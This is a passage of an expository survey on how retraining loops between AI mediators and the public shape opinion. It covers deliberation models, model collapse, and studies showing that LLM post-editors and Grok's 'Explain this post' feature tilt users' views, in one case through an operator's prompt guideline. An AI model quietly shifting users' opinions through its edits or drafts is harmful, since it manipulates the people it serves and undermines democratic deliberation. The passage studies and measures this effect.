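So the developer can work out the prior opinion from the record of the first three drafts, at least when there is no noise. With real participants, random differences between groups could easily be larger than the changes the developer needs to measure. The method also works only if the prior opinion stays fixed, which it doesn't when there is carry-over.

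### When the first draft decides

If the developer trains only on ratified statements (w = 1) and ε is below 1, the stable-point formula reduces to s = x*. The loop then returns to the public's prior opinion, however biased the first mediator's draft was. The return can be slow, since the remaining error halves about every three rounds with ε = 0.8 and about every 14 with ε = 0.95.

If w = 1 and ε = 1, people ratify every draft exactly as written, and the developer trains the next mediator on the result. Then s′ = s, so every position is stable and the first draft determines the outcome. A first draft at 0.80 yields 0.80 in every round, and one at 0.10 would yield 0.10. The prior opinion has no weight, and no amount of data from the loop would reveal it, because the ratified statements match the drafts in both cases.

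This differs from the general case that Hardt analyses, where no stable point exists if a model's influence has strength 1 and an independent signal is also present. In the deliberation model, the independent signal is people's own opinion, and its weight and the draft's weight sum to 1, so the signal has zero weight when ε is 1. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a Bayesian model of people and language models that learn from each other, and finds that false beliefs become entrenched because of two similar factors, the feedback loop and too much trust.

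The case ε = w = 1 is fragile. If the tilt has even 1% of the weight, the drafts move 1% of the remaining distance towards ν in each round and eventually converge to it. A very small tilt has little effect if people keep some attachment to their own opinions, but it determines where the drafts end up if they keep none, so the order in which one rounds these two small numbers to zero matters.

People might also react against a machine's draft, much as voters do in the underdog effect, which would make ε negative. With ε = −0.5, the drafts alternate above and below the stable point and settle at 0.43, while the public ratifies 0.39. The tilt's share is then 7%, less than its weight in a single retraining.

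### When opinions carry over

The model so far assumes that the public returns to x* before every round. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) makes a similar assumption in a simulation where an AI mediator drafts statements for lawmakers over several rounds. The lawmakers' positions stay fixed, and only the mediator's estimate of them changes. This assumption is reasonable if each round has new participants, but less so if the same public uses the mediator for years.

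Let x be what people think at the start of a round, and let δ be the carry-over, the fraction of the round's change in expressed opinion that becomes part of what they think before the next one:

x′ = (1 − δ)x + δy

People now ratify y = (1 − ε)x + εs, with their current opinion x in place of x*. Substituting this for y gives x′ = x + δε(s − x), so each round moves opinion towards the draft by a fraction δε of the gap. Opinion stops changing only when x = s, which makes y = s too. The draft stops changing only when s = wy + (1 − w)ν, which then becomes s = ws + (1 − w)ν. For w below 1, the only solution is s = ν. So if δ and ε are above 0 and w is below 1, the drafts and the public's opinion end at the model's tilt. The prior opinion affects only how long this takes.

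With δ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, it takes a long time. The table shows the drafts with and without carry-over, along with the public's opinion.

| Retrainings | Draft, no carry-over | Draft, δ = 0.1 | Public opinion, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.639 | 0.653 | 0.474 |
| 7 | 0.569 | 0.618 | 0.519 |
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.623 | 0.541 |
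| 30 | 0.543 | 0.688 | 0.641 |
| 100 | 0.543 | 0.779 | 0.770 |

The draft first moves towards the public, falling to 0.618 after seven retrainings. It then climbs back towards 0.8, and the public moves with it. Between the sixth and tenth retrainings the draft changes by less than 0.005, so a developer who stopped collecting data then would probably conclude that the loop had settled on a compromise. In the long run, the remaining distance to ν halves about every 29 rounds.

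Hardt's calculation from the first three drafts fails here too, giving a stable point of 0.60 when the true one is 0.80. Hardt notes that the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates the strength of a model's influence when people's responses vary from round to round.

How much this matters in practice depends on the length of a round and the size of δ. If δ is 0.01, the distance to ν halves about every 250 rounds. With one retraining a year, the public would have many other reasons to change its mind first. If everything carries over (δ = 1), the distance halves about every eight rounds. Full carry-over is extreme for a survey but less so for a negotiation, where each meeting starts from the positions reached at the end of the last. Bernardo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations*, linked successive meetings in a model of the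 decade of talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change.

Suppose people also feel a lasting pull towards their original opinion of 0.40, and in each round move 1% of the way back to it. The public then ends at 0.70 and the drafts at 0.73. If people move 5% of the way back, the public ends at 0.55 and the drafts at 0.64. Even a weak pull keeps the tilt from fully determining the outcome, but the public still ends well above where it started.

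If the population moved gradually towards a fixed response to each model, memory would only slow the loop down. The stable draft would stay at 0.543, since x* would still be part of the response. Carry-over has a different limit because it changes x* itself. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) gives an example in which memory can stop retraining from settling. Each outcome is the sum of 1, ε times the previous outcome and ε times the current prediction. Retraining settles only if ε is below ½, whereas without memory it settles for any ε below 1. The deliberation model cannot diverge like this, because every new position is an average of earlier positions and the tilt.

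If the developer trains only on ratified statements (w = 1), there is no tilt in training to pull the loop anywhere. Each round multiplies the gap between draft and opinion by ε(1 − δ), or 0.72, so the two meet fairly quickly. They meet at

[(1 − ε)x₀ + δεs₀]/[(1 − ε) + δε]

where x₀ is the first opinion and s₀ the first draft. This follows because the numerator keeps the same value from round to round when the current x and s replace x₀ and s₀. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 the first opinion has 71% of the weight and the first draft 29%, so the loop in the example ends at 0.51. Without carry-over, training only on ratified statements would have erased the first mediator's bias. A carry-over of a tenth is enough to make more than a quarter of it permanent.

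### A public that follows the bandwagon

People may also exaggerate a draft's leaning instead of moving a fixed fraction of the way towards it. A simple response function with this property is

R(s) = 3s² − 2s³

A draft at 0.6 leads people to ratify 0.648, and one at 0.4 leads them to ratify 0.352. Suppose the developer trains only on the ratified statement, so that s′ = R(s). Since R(s) = s at 0, 0.5 and 1, all three are stable points. But the slope of R at 0.5 is 1.5, so each retraining increases a small departure from that point by about half. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so nearby drafts move rapidly toward those points.

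If the first draft is 0.45, the next five are 0.425, 0.389, 0.336, 0.263 and 0.171, and after eight retrainings the draft is below 0.001. If the first draft is 0.55, the drafts rise by the same amounts and end at 1. So two mediators whose first drafts differed by a tenth of the scale would lead the same public to unanimous rejection in one case and unanimous support in the other.

A tilt has a different effect here than before. If it again has 10% of the weight, with ν = 0.8, then s′ = 0.9R(s) + 0.08, and the unstable point between the two outcomes falls from 0.50 to 0.41. A first draft of 0.45 now leads to 0.98 instead of 0. The tilt reverses the outcome for any first draft between 0.41 and 0.50 and makes little difference elsewhere, so its share of the weight is a poor predictor of how much it changes the outcome.

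### Many issues, free text and disagreement

This model has one issue, but real AI constitutions and citizens' assemblies cover many, which matters when people have to choose between measures. Hardt found that retraining with a penalty towards zero can distort the size of predictions but preserves their ranking, as long as the predictive model's influence is equally strong for all of them. A tilt that varies from issue to issue can change the ranking. Suppose the public rates the first measure at 0.40 and a second at 0.50, but the mediator's tilt is 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second. With the same weights as before, people ratify 0.51 for the first measure and 0.44 for the second.

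Free text is harder to fit into the averaging model. Every position in the model lies between the public's opinion, the first draft and the tilt, so a draft can never contain anything new. But in the session on compulsory voting, the Habermas Machine proposed government investment, which no point on a line from "against" to "in favour" represents. People may also approve a text because it is clear, or because it is vague enough for everyone to accept, without changing their position.

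The model's largest omission may be disagreement within the public. A single x* cannot show whether the spread of opinion narrows while the average stays the same, as happens in a network that Wu and colleagues analyse. The average can also behave differently when some people are more easily led than others. Suppose half the public starts at 0.2 and moves 90% of the way to a draft, while the other half starts at 0.6 and moves 50% of the way. Their average starting opinion is 0.40. If each ratified statement is the average of the positions they move to, and the developer trains only on these statements, the loop settles at 0.53. The second group has five times the weight of the first because it keeps 50% of its starting opinion, while the first keeps 10%.

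Stubbornness can matter even more when it depends on the outcome of earlier rounds. In *Intransigence or compromise*, Wang, Sennhed and colleagues (2026) modelled a series of discussions among five people with equal influence on one another. One person's opinion starts at 1 and the other four start at 0, and each discussion begins with the opinions people held at the end of the last. If everyone is slightly and equally stubborn, the group converges on the average, 0.2. In a second version, the group votes after each discussion, and anyone too far from the median refuses to change their opinion at all in the next discussion. The lone dissenter then holds out while the others move closer, and the group converges on 0.71.

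## The view that the loop returns to what the public thinks

People come to a deliberation with opinions that the mediator did not give them. Someone who opposes a road because it would run past her house will probably still oppose it next year, whatever a draft said. On this view, these opinions correct errors in the drafts. If a draft overstates support for the road, people revise it part of the way back toward their own opinions before they approve it. The next mediator learns from the corrected text, so the error shrinks with each round. A mediator that learns only to match what people express does not pull the drafts in any other direction. In the small model of the loop, the drafts do end at the public's prior opinion if the developer trains only on ratified statements, people keep some attachment to their own views, and nothing carries over between rounds.

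### How a weak signal outlasts a strong influence

The most general argument for this view comes from Hardt, who uses the term "stable signal" for the part of an outcome that does not depend on the model. In his example, 90% of a click on a video platform depends on how prominently the platform displayed the video, and 10% on the video's quality. The predictions still end up tracking quality, because quality affects the clicks in every round while the effect of the first ranking fades. After one retraining, 90% of that effect remains, after two, 81%, and after 22, less than 10%.

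The argument extends to influence so strong that plain retraining would diverge. Suppose that a score of 0 is neutral, that people's reactions double whatever score the mediator gives a measure, and that their own opinion adds only a tenth of its value:

y = 0.1x* + 2s

The scores then grow without limit. If the developer penalizes large scores in a way that divides each retrained score by 5, the scores settle at a thirtieth of x*. A measure that the public likes twice as much as another still gets twice the score, although neither score shows how much the public likes it.

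A developer who needs only a ranking can rescale the scores instead. One can picture a mediator's scores on many measures as an arrow, whose direction records how the measures compare. After each retraining, the developer shrinks or stretches the arrow to length 1. If the public's own opinion has weight a and the mediator's influence has weight b, the angle φ between the mediator's arrow and the public's satisfies

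tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (b/(a + b))ᵗ tan(φ₀/2)

With a = 0.1 and b = 2, the right-hand side halves about every 14 rounds. The bound covers every first mediator except one whose arrow points exactly opposite to the public's.

Hardt also proved that the first model's bias fades when the strength of people's reactions varies from round to round, provided that the penalty is large enough to contain the strongest reactions. All these results assume that a stable signal exists. Under that assumption, retraining can recover the signal even if it is weak, but the results cannot establish that people hold an independent opinion on a given public question.

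### Peer influence inside a retraining loop

People also influence one another, and Wu and colleagues worked out what happens when they do so between retrainings. They started from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 and which can explain why people who influence each other go on disagreeing. Each person has a starting opinion and repeatedly averages it with the opinions of her acquaintances:

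new opinion = (1 − α) × starting opinion + α × average of acquaintances' current opinions

Here α is her susceptibility to peers. If it is 0, she never changes her mind. If everyone's is 1, the starting opinions are no longer used after the first step, and the model becomes Morris DeGroot's older one, in which connected groups usually reach agreement. Between these extremes, people move closer together, but their starting opinions keep them from fully agreeing.

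Wu and colleagues put this process inside a loop. A platform predicts each person's opinion, and each person starts the round with an opinion some fraction of the way from her innate opinion to the prediction. People then talk for a number of steps, and the platform observes the opinions they express and retrains. Most of the terms in this model have counterparts in the deliberation model.

| Platform model | Deliberation model |
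|---|---|
| Innate opinion | Prior opinion x* |
| Prediction for one person | Draft s |
| Susceptibility to the platform | Draft influence ε |
| Opinion expressed after talking to peers | Ratified statement y |
| Perfect prediction of last round's opinions | Training weight w = 1 |
| Return to the innate opinion before each round | Carry-over δ = 0 |
| Susceptibility to peers, α | None |

They proved that if the network is connected and at least one person has α below 1, the loop converges to a single stable point, however strong the platform's influence is. When everyone's ε is below 1, the remaining error shrinks each round by a factor that, in the long run, is at most the highest ε in the population, so the guaranteed speed depends on the most easily led person.

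The strongest support for the view comes from regular networks, where everyone has the same number of acquaintances. If people also do not differ in their susceptibility to the platform or to their peers, the average opinion at the stable point equals the average innate opinion. The variance of opinion falls as ε rises.

The smallest regular network consists of two acquaintances. Suppose their innate opinions are 0.2 and 0.6, each has α = 0.5, and they talk until their opinions stop changing. The table shows their final opinions.

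| ε | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.360 | 0.440 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.382 | 0.418 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.395 | 0.405 | 0.40 |

With no platform influence, conversation reduces the gap between the two people from 0.4 to 0.133. With ε = 0.8, the platform's accurate predictions carry part of that agreement into the next conversation, which ends with a gap of 0.062. The gap falls to 0.043 after another round and settles at 0.036. In this model the platform amplifies a narrowing that starts with conversation, so if the two never talked (α = 0), perfect prediction would leave them at 0.2 and 0.6 forever.

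As ε approaches 1, everyone's opinion converges on the same value, even though each person still gives weight to her starting opinion in every conversation. This consensus is a weighted average of the innate opinions. It is the plain average on a regular network with equal susceptibilities, but it can be very different from the plain average on other networks.

Suppose one person in a group of five knows the other four, who do not know one another. The central person's innate opinion is 1 and the others' is 0, so the average is 0.2. With α = 0.5 for everyone and no platform, conversation alone raises the average to 0.40, because all four listen to the same person. With ε = 0.8 it rises to 0.47, and as ε approaches 1 it approaches 0.50. The equations imply that when people are equally susceptible, their weight in the consensus is proportional to their number of acquaintances. The central person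 has four acquaintances and the others have one each, so the central person has half the weight. The loop still returns to people's innate opinions, but it weights them unequally.

Differences in how easily predictions move people have a similar effect. For a group that talks until it agrees, and in which no member has more pull than another, Wu and colleagues derived the consensus

Σ(1 − εᵢ)xᵢ* / Σ(1 − εᵢ)

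Each person's weight is the share of her own opinion she keeps when she sees a prediction, as in the small model's two-group example.

### The simulation on Pokec

Wu and colleagues ran the loop on a connected group of 2,163 users of Pokec, a Slovak social network, to see whether the narrowing also occurs on an irregular network with imperfect predictions. Pokec profiles include a free-text field about smoking, and the researchers used the sentiment score of each entry as the user's innate opinion. The platform observed 80% of the users and predicted the other 20%.

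The study compared four ways of predicting users' opinions: perfect prediction, assigning unobserved users the average of the observed opinions, a least-squares regression, and a small neural network. The regression and the network used features extracted from the profiles. The platform retrained 30 times, with 100 steps of conversation between retrainings. People's susceptibility averaged about 0.9 to the platform and about 0.1 to peers.

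With all four methods, the variance ended close to zero, below both its initial value and the value that conversation alone would have produced. In a separate calculation with perfect predictions and the same ε for everyone, a higher ε again meant less variance at the stable point. The neural network was less dependable. With it, opinions diverged or followed no clear trend in some further runs that tested how one user's opinion responded to changes in others'.

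The simulation used real people's network and opinions on smoking, but assumed how they would react to predictions. Its average susceptibility of 0.9 is also very high, so it cannot show how much a real platform would narrow opinion. It adds to the theorems by showing that the narrowing does not depend on a perfectly regular network or perfect predictions.

### When human text stays in the training data

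Developers of generative models face a related problem, because a growing share of the text and images available for training comes from earlier models. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rare parts of the original data, an effect they named model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that Shumailov's group demonstrated the effect in OPT-125m, a small language model.

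A bell curve shows why this happens. Suppose a developer fits a curve to some data, draws a sample from it, fits a new curve to that sample, and keeps repeating the process. A small sample tends to miss the extremes, so the fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow, and because each later sample comes only from the previous curve, nothing restores what was lost. The expected width halves in about 25 rounds with 10 points per round, and in about 270 rounds with 100 points. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that the width shrinks to zero for a curve in any number of dimensions, and more slowly when the samples are larger.

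They also proved that real data can prevent the collapse. Let r be the number of generated items for each real item in the training set. Retraining settles on the model that best fits the real data if the first model is close enough to it and

r(1 + c) < ½

where c is zero when the best available model fits the real data perfectly and grows as the fit gets worse. With a perfect fit, up to a third of the training set can consist of generated items. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The real items can be the same ones every time, so the developer does not have to collect new data.

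In experiments, Bertrand and colleagues retrained image generators on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (50,000 small pictures) and FFHQ (70,000 faces). Quality deteriorated whenever a model trained only on its own images. One type of generator remained stable on CIFAR-10 even with as many generated images as real ones, but on FFHQ it was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones.

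For language models, Hardt derived a simpler rule that assumes unlimited data. If generated text is a fixed share λ of each new training set and the rest is fresh human text, each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the human text by λ. The model therefore converges for any share below 1. The small model follows the same rule, with ε in place of λ, when the developer trains only on ratified statements. If people move 80% of the way to each draft, the developer is in effect training on 80% generated text, even if people formally approved every word.

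*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, raised a different objection to the early results. Models had collapsed when each generation's output replaced the original data, but developers usually keep old data and add to it. The paper reports that models did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data. It leaves to future work the case in which humans select the generated data, as they do when they ratify statements.

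Keeping all earlier data protects variety, but it also preserves the leanings of early mediators, a drawback that matters more for a mediator than for an image generator. Hardt calculated that if a tenth of each round's new data comes from people and the developer keeps all earlier data, halving the remaining error takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If the developer instead trains only on each round's new data, in the same mixture, the error falls by nine tenths in 22 rounds.

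Later research has not settled the dispute. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in clean data reduces collapse in many classes of model. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that image generators can drift from the real data even with fresh real data in every round, because small errors in the method accumulate.

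Part of the disagreement is about words. *Position* (2025), a paper that criticises alarm about model collapse, counts eight definitions of the term in the literature, some of which conflict. A model that stops improving has collapsed under one definition but not under another that requires its errors to grow without limit. The results do agree that text from people the model has not influenced helps keep it from drifting. In the deliberation loop, the opinions that the Habermas Machine's participants write before they see a draft are text of this kind, and a developer could give them more weight in training. They would help less if the same people had taken part before, because their new opinions might reflect earlier drafts.

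### One wrong prediction, and influence between strangers

Wu and colleagues also examined a platform that predicts everyone's opinion accurately except one person's, for whom it always predicts an opinion of its choosing. Suppose ten people all know one another, have α = 0.5 and hold an innate opinion of 0. The platform predicts 1 for one of them, who moves 80% of the way to 1 before the conversation starts. A second person ignores the platform completely.

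If the other eight ignore the platform too, the group's average rises to 0.08. If they move 80% of the way to their own predictions, it rises to 0.17, even though those predictions match what they express. The person who ignores the platform then ends at 0.09 instead of 0.04, because everyone she talks to has moved. If the eight follow their predictions completely, the average reaches 0.40. Wu and colleagues proved in general that, in a group where everyone knows everyone, one misplaced person has a larger effect when the other members are more susceptible to accurate predictions. On the Pokec network, they steered a random 10% of users towards 1 and found that the opinion of a user who ignored the platform drifted further from its starting point as retraining continued.

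This result weakens the argument that matching people's opinions doesn't push them in any direction. A mediator can represent nearly everyone correctly, and its accurate statements will still spread an error it made about someone else. A system that summarises paragraphs of free text could realistically misread a participant. Random mistakes might cancel out over many groups, but a mediator that misread the same kind of person every time would shift the whole public's opinions.

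Predictions also carry influence between people who never meet. *How predictions drive consensus*, from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, gives the example of a shopper who views five products and buys a laptop. A stranger who views the same five products then gets a recommendation for that laptop. In the formal model, a platform observes only some people and predicts the average of their opinions for everyone else. Wu and colleagues proved that a change in one observed person's innate opinion changes the final opinion of an unobserved person who ignores her peers, as long as the platform has some influence on her.

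In the same way, a mediator that learned from a few thousand participants could influence a much larger public. Suppose the participants' average opinion is 0.40 and an outsider with a prior opinion of 0.60 reads the drafts. With ε = 0.8, her opinion moves to 0.44. Her opinion is not in the training data, so it can affect the drafts only if she persuades a participant. The loop returns to the opinion of the people whose data the developer collects, who may not represent the public.

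### Assumptions that a mediator breaks

The platform in these theorems makes a separate prediction for each person, whereas a mediator writes one statement for the whole group. This difference does not refute the view. If the two acquaintances in the earlier example never talked but both read a draft at their average of 0.40, then with ε = 0.8 they would move to 0.36 and 0.44. Their average would stay the same, but the shared draft would bring their opinions closer together even without any conversation.

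A more important assumption is that people in the platform model return to the same innate opinion before every round, so no effect on their opinions carries over to the next. Members of a real public may also respond at different speeds. Brown and colleagues studied populations in which some groups get the information and resources to respond to a new model sooner than others. If some people responded later to a new mediator, the developer's latest data would mix reactions to the current mediator with reactions to earlier ones.

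The platform's first prediction also comes from people's innate opinions, so the loop starts at the point it is meant to return to. As in the small model, the starting point doesn't matter in the long run if everyone's ε is below 1, but it determines the outcome if everyone's ε is 1. A real mediator starts with its own bias. Developers may also train it on what people approve of, which may differ from what they think.

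Finally, the platform has no content of its own, and giving it some can reverse the result. In *Social Learning under Platform Influence*, Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) modelled a platform that shows each person articles from a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlet, whichever is closer to that person's current opinion. The outlets' positions never change. If the platform's influence is strong, it usually produces lasting disagreement, and people can end up with more extreme opinions than anyone held at the start. For example, suppose the outlets stand at 0 and 1, two acquaintances start at 0.4 and 0.6, and the platform influences each of them eight times as strongly as the other person does. They end at 0.1 and 0.9.

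## The view that the loop settles on the model's own leanings

Hardt showed that a weak signal can outlast a strong influence if it is present in every round. This applies to a mediating model's leanings as well as to people's own opinions. If the model always leans the same way, people correct part of the lean before they approve each statement, but it returns in the next draft. On this view, the model's leanings are a second stable signal, and the loop settles somewhere between them and the public's prior opinion. If people are easily led, that point can be much closer to the model's leanings.

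The view depends on whether models lean consistently when they handle other people's words and whether a small lean adds up. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied both questions using AI systems that edit or explain social media posts.

### Opinions that shift when a model edits a post

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered its users an AI tool for improving their posts. To find out whether such tools preserve the writer's opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen). Anyone can download eight of the models, but the ninth, gpt-5.6-luna, is proprietary. The models turned one-sentence arguments into posts and improved existing tweets on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms. Their instructions were to keep the user's voice and meaning.

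The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with five classifiers, which compare a text's embedding with the average embeddings of human texts on each side of the issue. The classifiers' combined accuracy was about 87% on the human tweets and 90% on the human arguments. The bias of an edit is the edited post's score minus the original's. The main analysis excluded edits that moved a post to the other side of the issue, because users would be unlikely to share them.

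All nine models introduced biases, and the effect was significant for all but a few combinations of model and topic. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, made tweets more favourable to feminism, abortion, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. One feminist's tweet joked that wanting a better world for everyone must make its writer ugly. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it as a proud declaration, which raised its score from 0.70 to 0.97.

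Most of the edits left out of the main analysis leaned the same way. The table shows how often two of the models moved a tweet to the other side.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | gpt-5.6-luna: against to in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
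| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The proprietary model reversed far fewer tweets, but its reversals on the first three topics were just as one-sided. Some reversals probably came from missed sarcasm. One tweet mocked alarm about cracking ice and called climate change a hoax in its hashtag, and Ministral 3 8B turned it into a sincere warning. If one side is more sarcastic, the edits of a model that misses sarcasm will favour the other side, even if the model has no political leaning. The classifiers may also have misjudged some edited posts, and the researchers recommend repeating the measurements with human readers.

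In a comparison of five models, the opinions the models stated on each topic when asked correlated moderately with their editing bias (r = 0.41). Atheism was an exception, since the models spoke well of it but edited tweets against it. A developer who only asked a mediator for its opinions could therefore miss a tilt in how it edits, or get the direction wrong. The biases were also similar across model families, perhaps because their training data overlap. If so, a government that used several companies' models as mediators would cancel out little of the tilt.

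### How conversation enlarges a small bias

Tsirtsis and colleagues then built a mathematical model of a network in which an AI edits what people tell one another. It extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Wu and colleagues also used. If someone holds opinion x, her acquaintances perceive

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here m is the weight of the original opinion in the edited post, and ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. In each round, people update their opinions as follows:

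new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of acquaintances' edited opinions

The weight λ represents a person's stubbornness. The researchers compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone and whose opinion is always ν.

They proved that opinions converge to a single equilibrium. The formula for the average is simple if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, as when friends influence each other equally. Conversation alone then leaves the average at its starting value, x̄₀. With the AI, the average x̄ stops changing when

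x̄ = λx̄₀ + (1 − λ)[mx̄ + (1 − m)ν]

Solving for x̄ and subtracting x̄₀ gives

x̄ − x̄₀ = [(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))] × (1 − m)(ν − x̄₀)

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − x̄₀), is the one-off bias, which is the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once. The fraction in square brackets is the amplification factor.

Suppose λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, the average starting opinion is 0.40, and the AI's neutral point is 0.80. The first edit raises the average opinion expressed in posts from 0.40 to 0.48, a one-off bias of 0.08. After reading the edited posts, people hold an average opinion of 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.456. The AI edits this to 0.525 in the next round of posts, and the average opinion rises to 0.487. It eventually settles at 0.527, which is 0.127 above its starting value and 1.59 times the one-off bias. A public that leaned against a measure now leans slightly in favour,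 although each edit gave the writer's opinion 80% of the weight.

The table shows the long-run shift for the same starting opinion and neutral point, with the amplification factor in brackets.

| Stubbornness λ | m = 0.95 (one-off bias 0.02) | m = 0.8 (one-off bias 0.08) | m = 0.5 (one-off bias 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.124 (6.2) | 0.257 (3.2) | 0.327 (1.6) |
| 0.3 | 0.042 (2.1) | 0.127 (1.6) | 0.215 (1.1) |
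| 0.5 | 0.019 (1.0) | 0.067 (0.8) | 0.133 (0.7) |

Gentler edits cause smaller shifts, but conversation multiplies those shifts by a larger factor. As m approaches 1, the factor approaches (1 − λ)/λ, which is 9 for λ = 0.1. This amplification is the strongest support for the view, because an edit too slight for any user to object to can still move the average a long way. But the factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) > λ, so there is no amplification when people give at least half the weight to their starting opinions.

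At the other extreme, people with no stubbornness would end at ν however light the edits were. AlMahmoud and Mallmann-trenn (2024), in *Harmonizing vs Polarizing Platform Influence Functions*, proved a related result for a platform that pulls each opinion x towards some value f(x). If nothing draws people back to their starting opinions, they can all stay at the same opinion y only if f(y) = y. The functions they studied treat the two sides of an issue alike, but the same reasoning applies to a function that favors one side.

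For the average opinion, these equations are the same as those of the small deliberation model, with 1 − λ as the draft influence and m as the training weight. In that model, retraining feeds the mediator's earlier output back into its next draft. Here people feed it back themselves, by repeating opinions they formed from edited posts. So a tilt can accumulate at the pace of conversation, even if the developer never retrains the AI.

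How much it accumulates depends mainly on λ, and modellers choose very different values. Wu and colleagues simulated opinions on Pokec by assuming that people give their peers about 10% of the weight (λ = 0.9). With that value, the edits in the example would move the average by less than 0.01. Experiments have supported the Friedkin–Johnsen model for ordinary conversation, but the right λ for a public that talks through an AI has to be measured separately.

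The effect also depends on whose words the AI edits. Suppose the public is the earlier group of five, in which four people know only the central person, and λ is again 0.3. The group's average rises by 0.087 if only the central person uses the AI, but by 0.020 if only one of the others does. A mediator that drafts a single statement for everyone to read is more like the central person.

### Simulations on a Twitter network

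Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped several of these assumptions in simulations on a network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follower links. They estimated f for each topic from Gemma 3 12B's edits, so the pull on an opinion could vary along the scale. In the main runs, the model edited all posts from 60% of users, and stubbornness averaged 0.3. Users started with opinions around 0.25 or 0.75, with about 40% of them on the favourable side.

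The stronger the model's bias on a topic, the further the average opinion moved in the direction of that bias over 100 rounds. On abortion, the average user was initially opposed but became more favourable as more people used the AI. The shift was largest, at 8.9 times the one-off bias, when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. That ratio is the highest across a range of assumed populations, not a typical value. Results were similar on networks from Facebook and Google Plus.

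The simulation used real links between users but artificial opinions and reactions. It assumed that readers take an edited post as the writer's true opinion and that users accept every edit. The researchers say that only a large study on a live platform could establish the effect in practice.

### A guideline that tilted Grok

A mediator's bias can also come from its operator's instructions. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that it supported conservative or liberal views, the bias in its edits shifted accordingly. They then audited "Explain this post", a widely used feature of the social network X. When a user presses it, xAI's model Grok adds three short points of context.

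The researchers reproduced the feature with the prompt that X had published. They ran it five times on each of 78 tweets about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, which produced 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim's stance. For pro-choice tweets, 35% of the claims supported the tweet's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life tweets, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life tweet than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

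X's prompt contained four guidelines for a good answer, and the researchers removed them one at a time. One asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it raised the gap by 20 points, and without it Grok showed no statistically significant bias. The other three guidelines did not significantly increase the gap.

The audit covered only one topic and used tweets from 2016, but it shows that an operator can introduce a tilt with a sentence that never mentions the topic. This tilt was also the opposite of Gemma's, whose edits favoured abortion. The models' similar leanings are a poor guide to what a particular mediator will do, because its operator may add a leaning through the prompt.

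### Locking in an early belief

A loop can also entrench a belief that did not come from the model. Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues studied this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their formal model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person takes a new measurement, with some random error, and tells the AI her current belief. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person combines with her own measurements. More confident beliefs get more weight.

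The trouble is that people count the same evidence twice. Someone who tells the AI her belief later hears it again as part of the AI's answer, and she treats that answer as independent confirmation. The AI makes the same mistake when it learns from her more confident belief. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, τ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and τ₂ each person's trust in the AI. Trust of 1 means taking another's stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. The group settles on a false value, with probability 1, if

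(N − 1)τ₁τ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough to meet the condition. The researchers note that people may trust an answer less when it pools the beliefs of a larger group, so large groups do not automatically meet it. They simulated the process 15 times at each of three values of (N − 1)τ₁τ₂. The group's belief approached the truth at 0.9 and 1.0, though with too much confidence at 1.0. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

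Suppose 100 people and the AI trust one another at 0.11, so that (N − 1)τ₁τ₂ = 1.21. In the long run, confidence grows by a factor of √1.21 = 1.1 per round, while the genuine evidence grows only by a fixed amount. New measurements soon count for almost nothing. The first ten rounds keep about 61% of the weight in the group's belief, however many rounds follow. If people averaged their measurements, those ten rounds would have 1% of the weight after 1,000 rounds.

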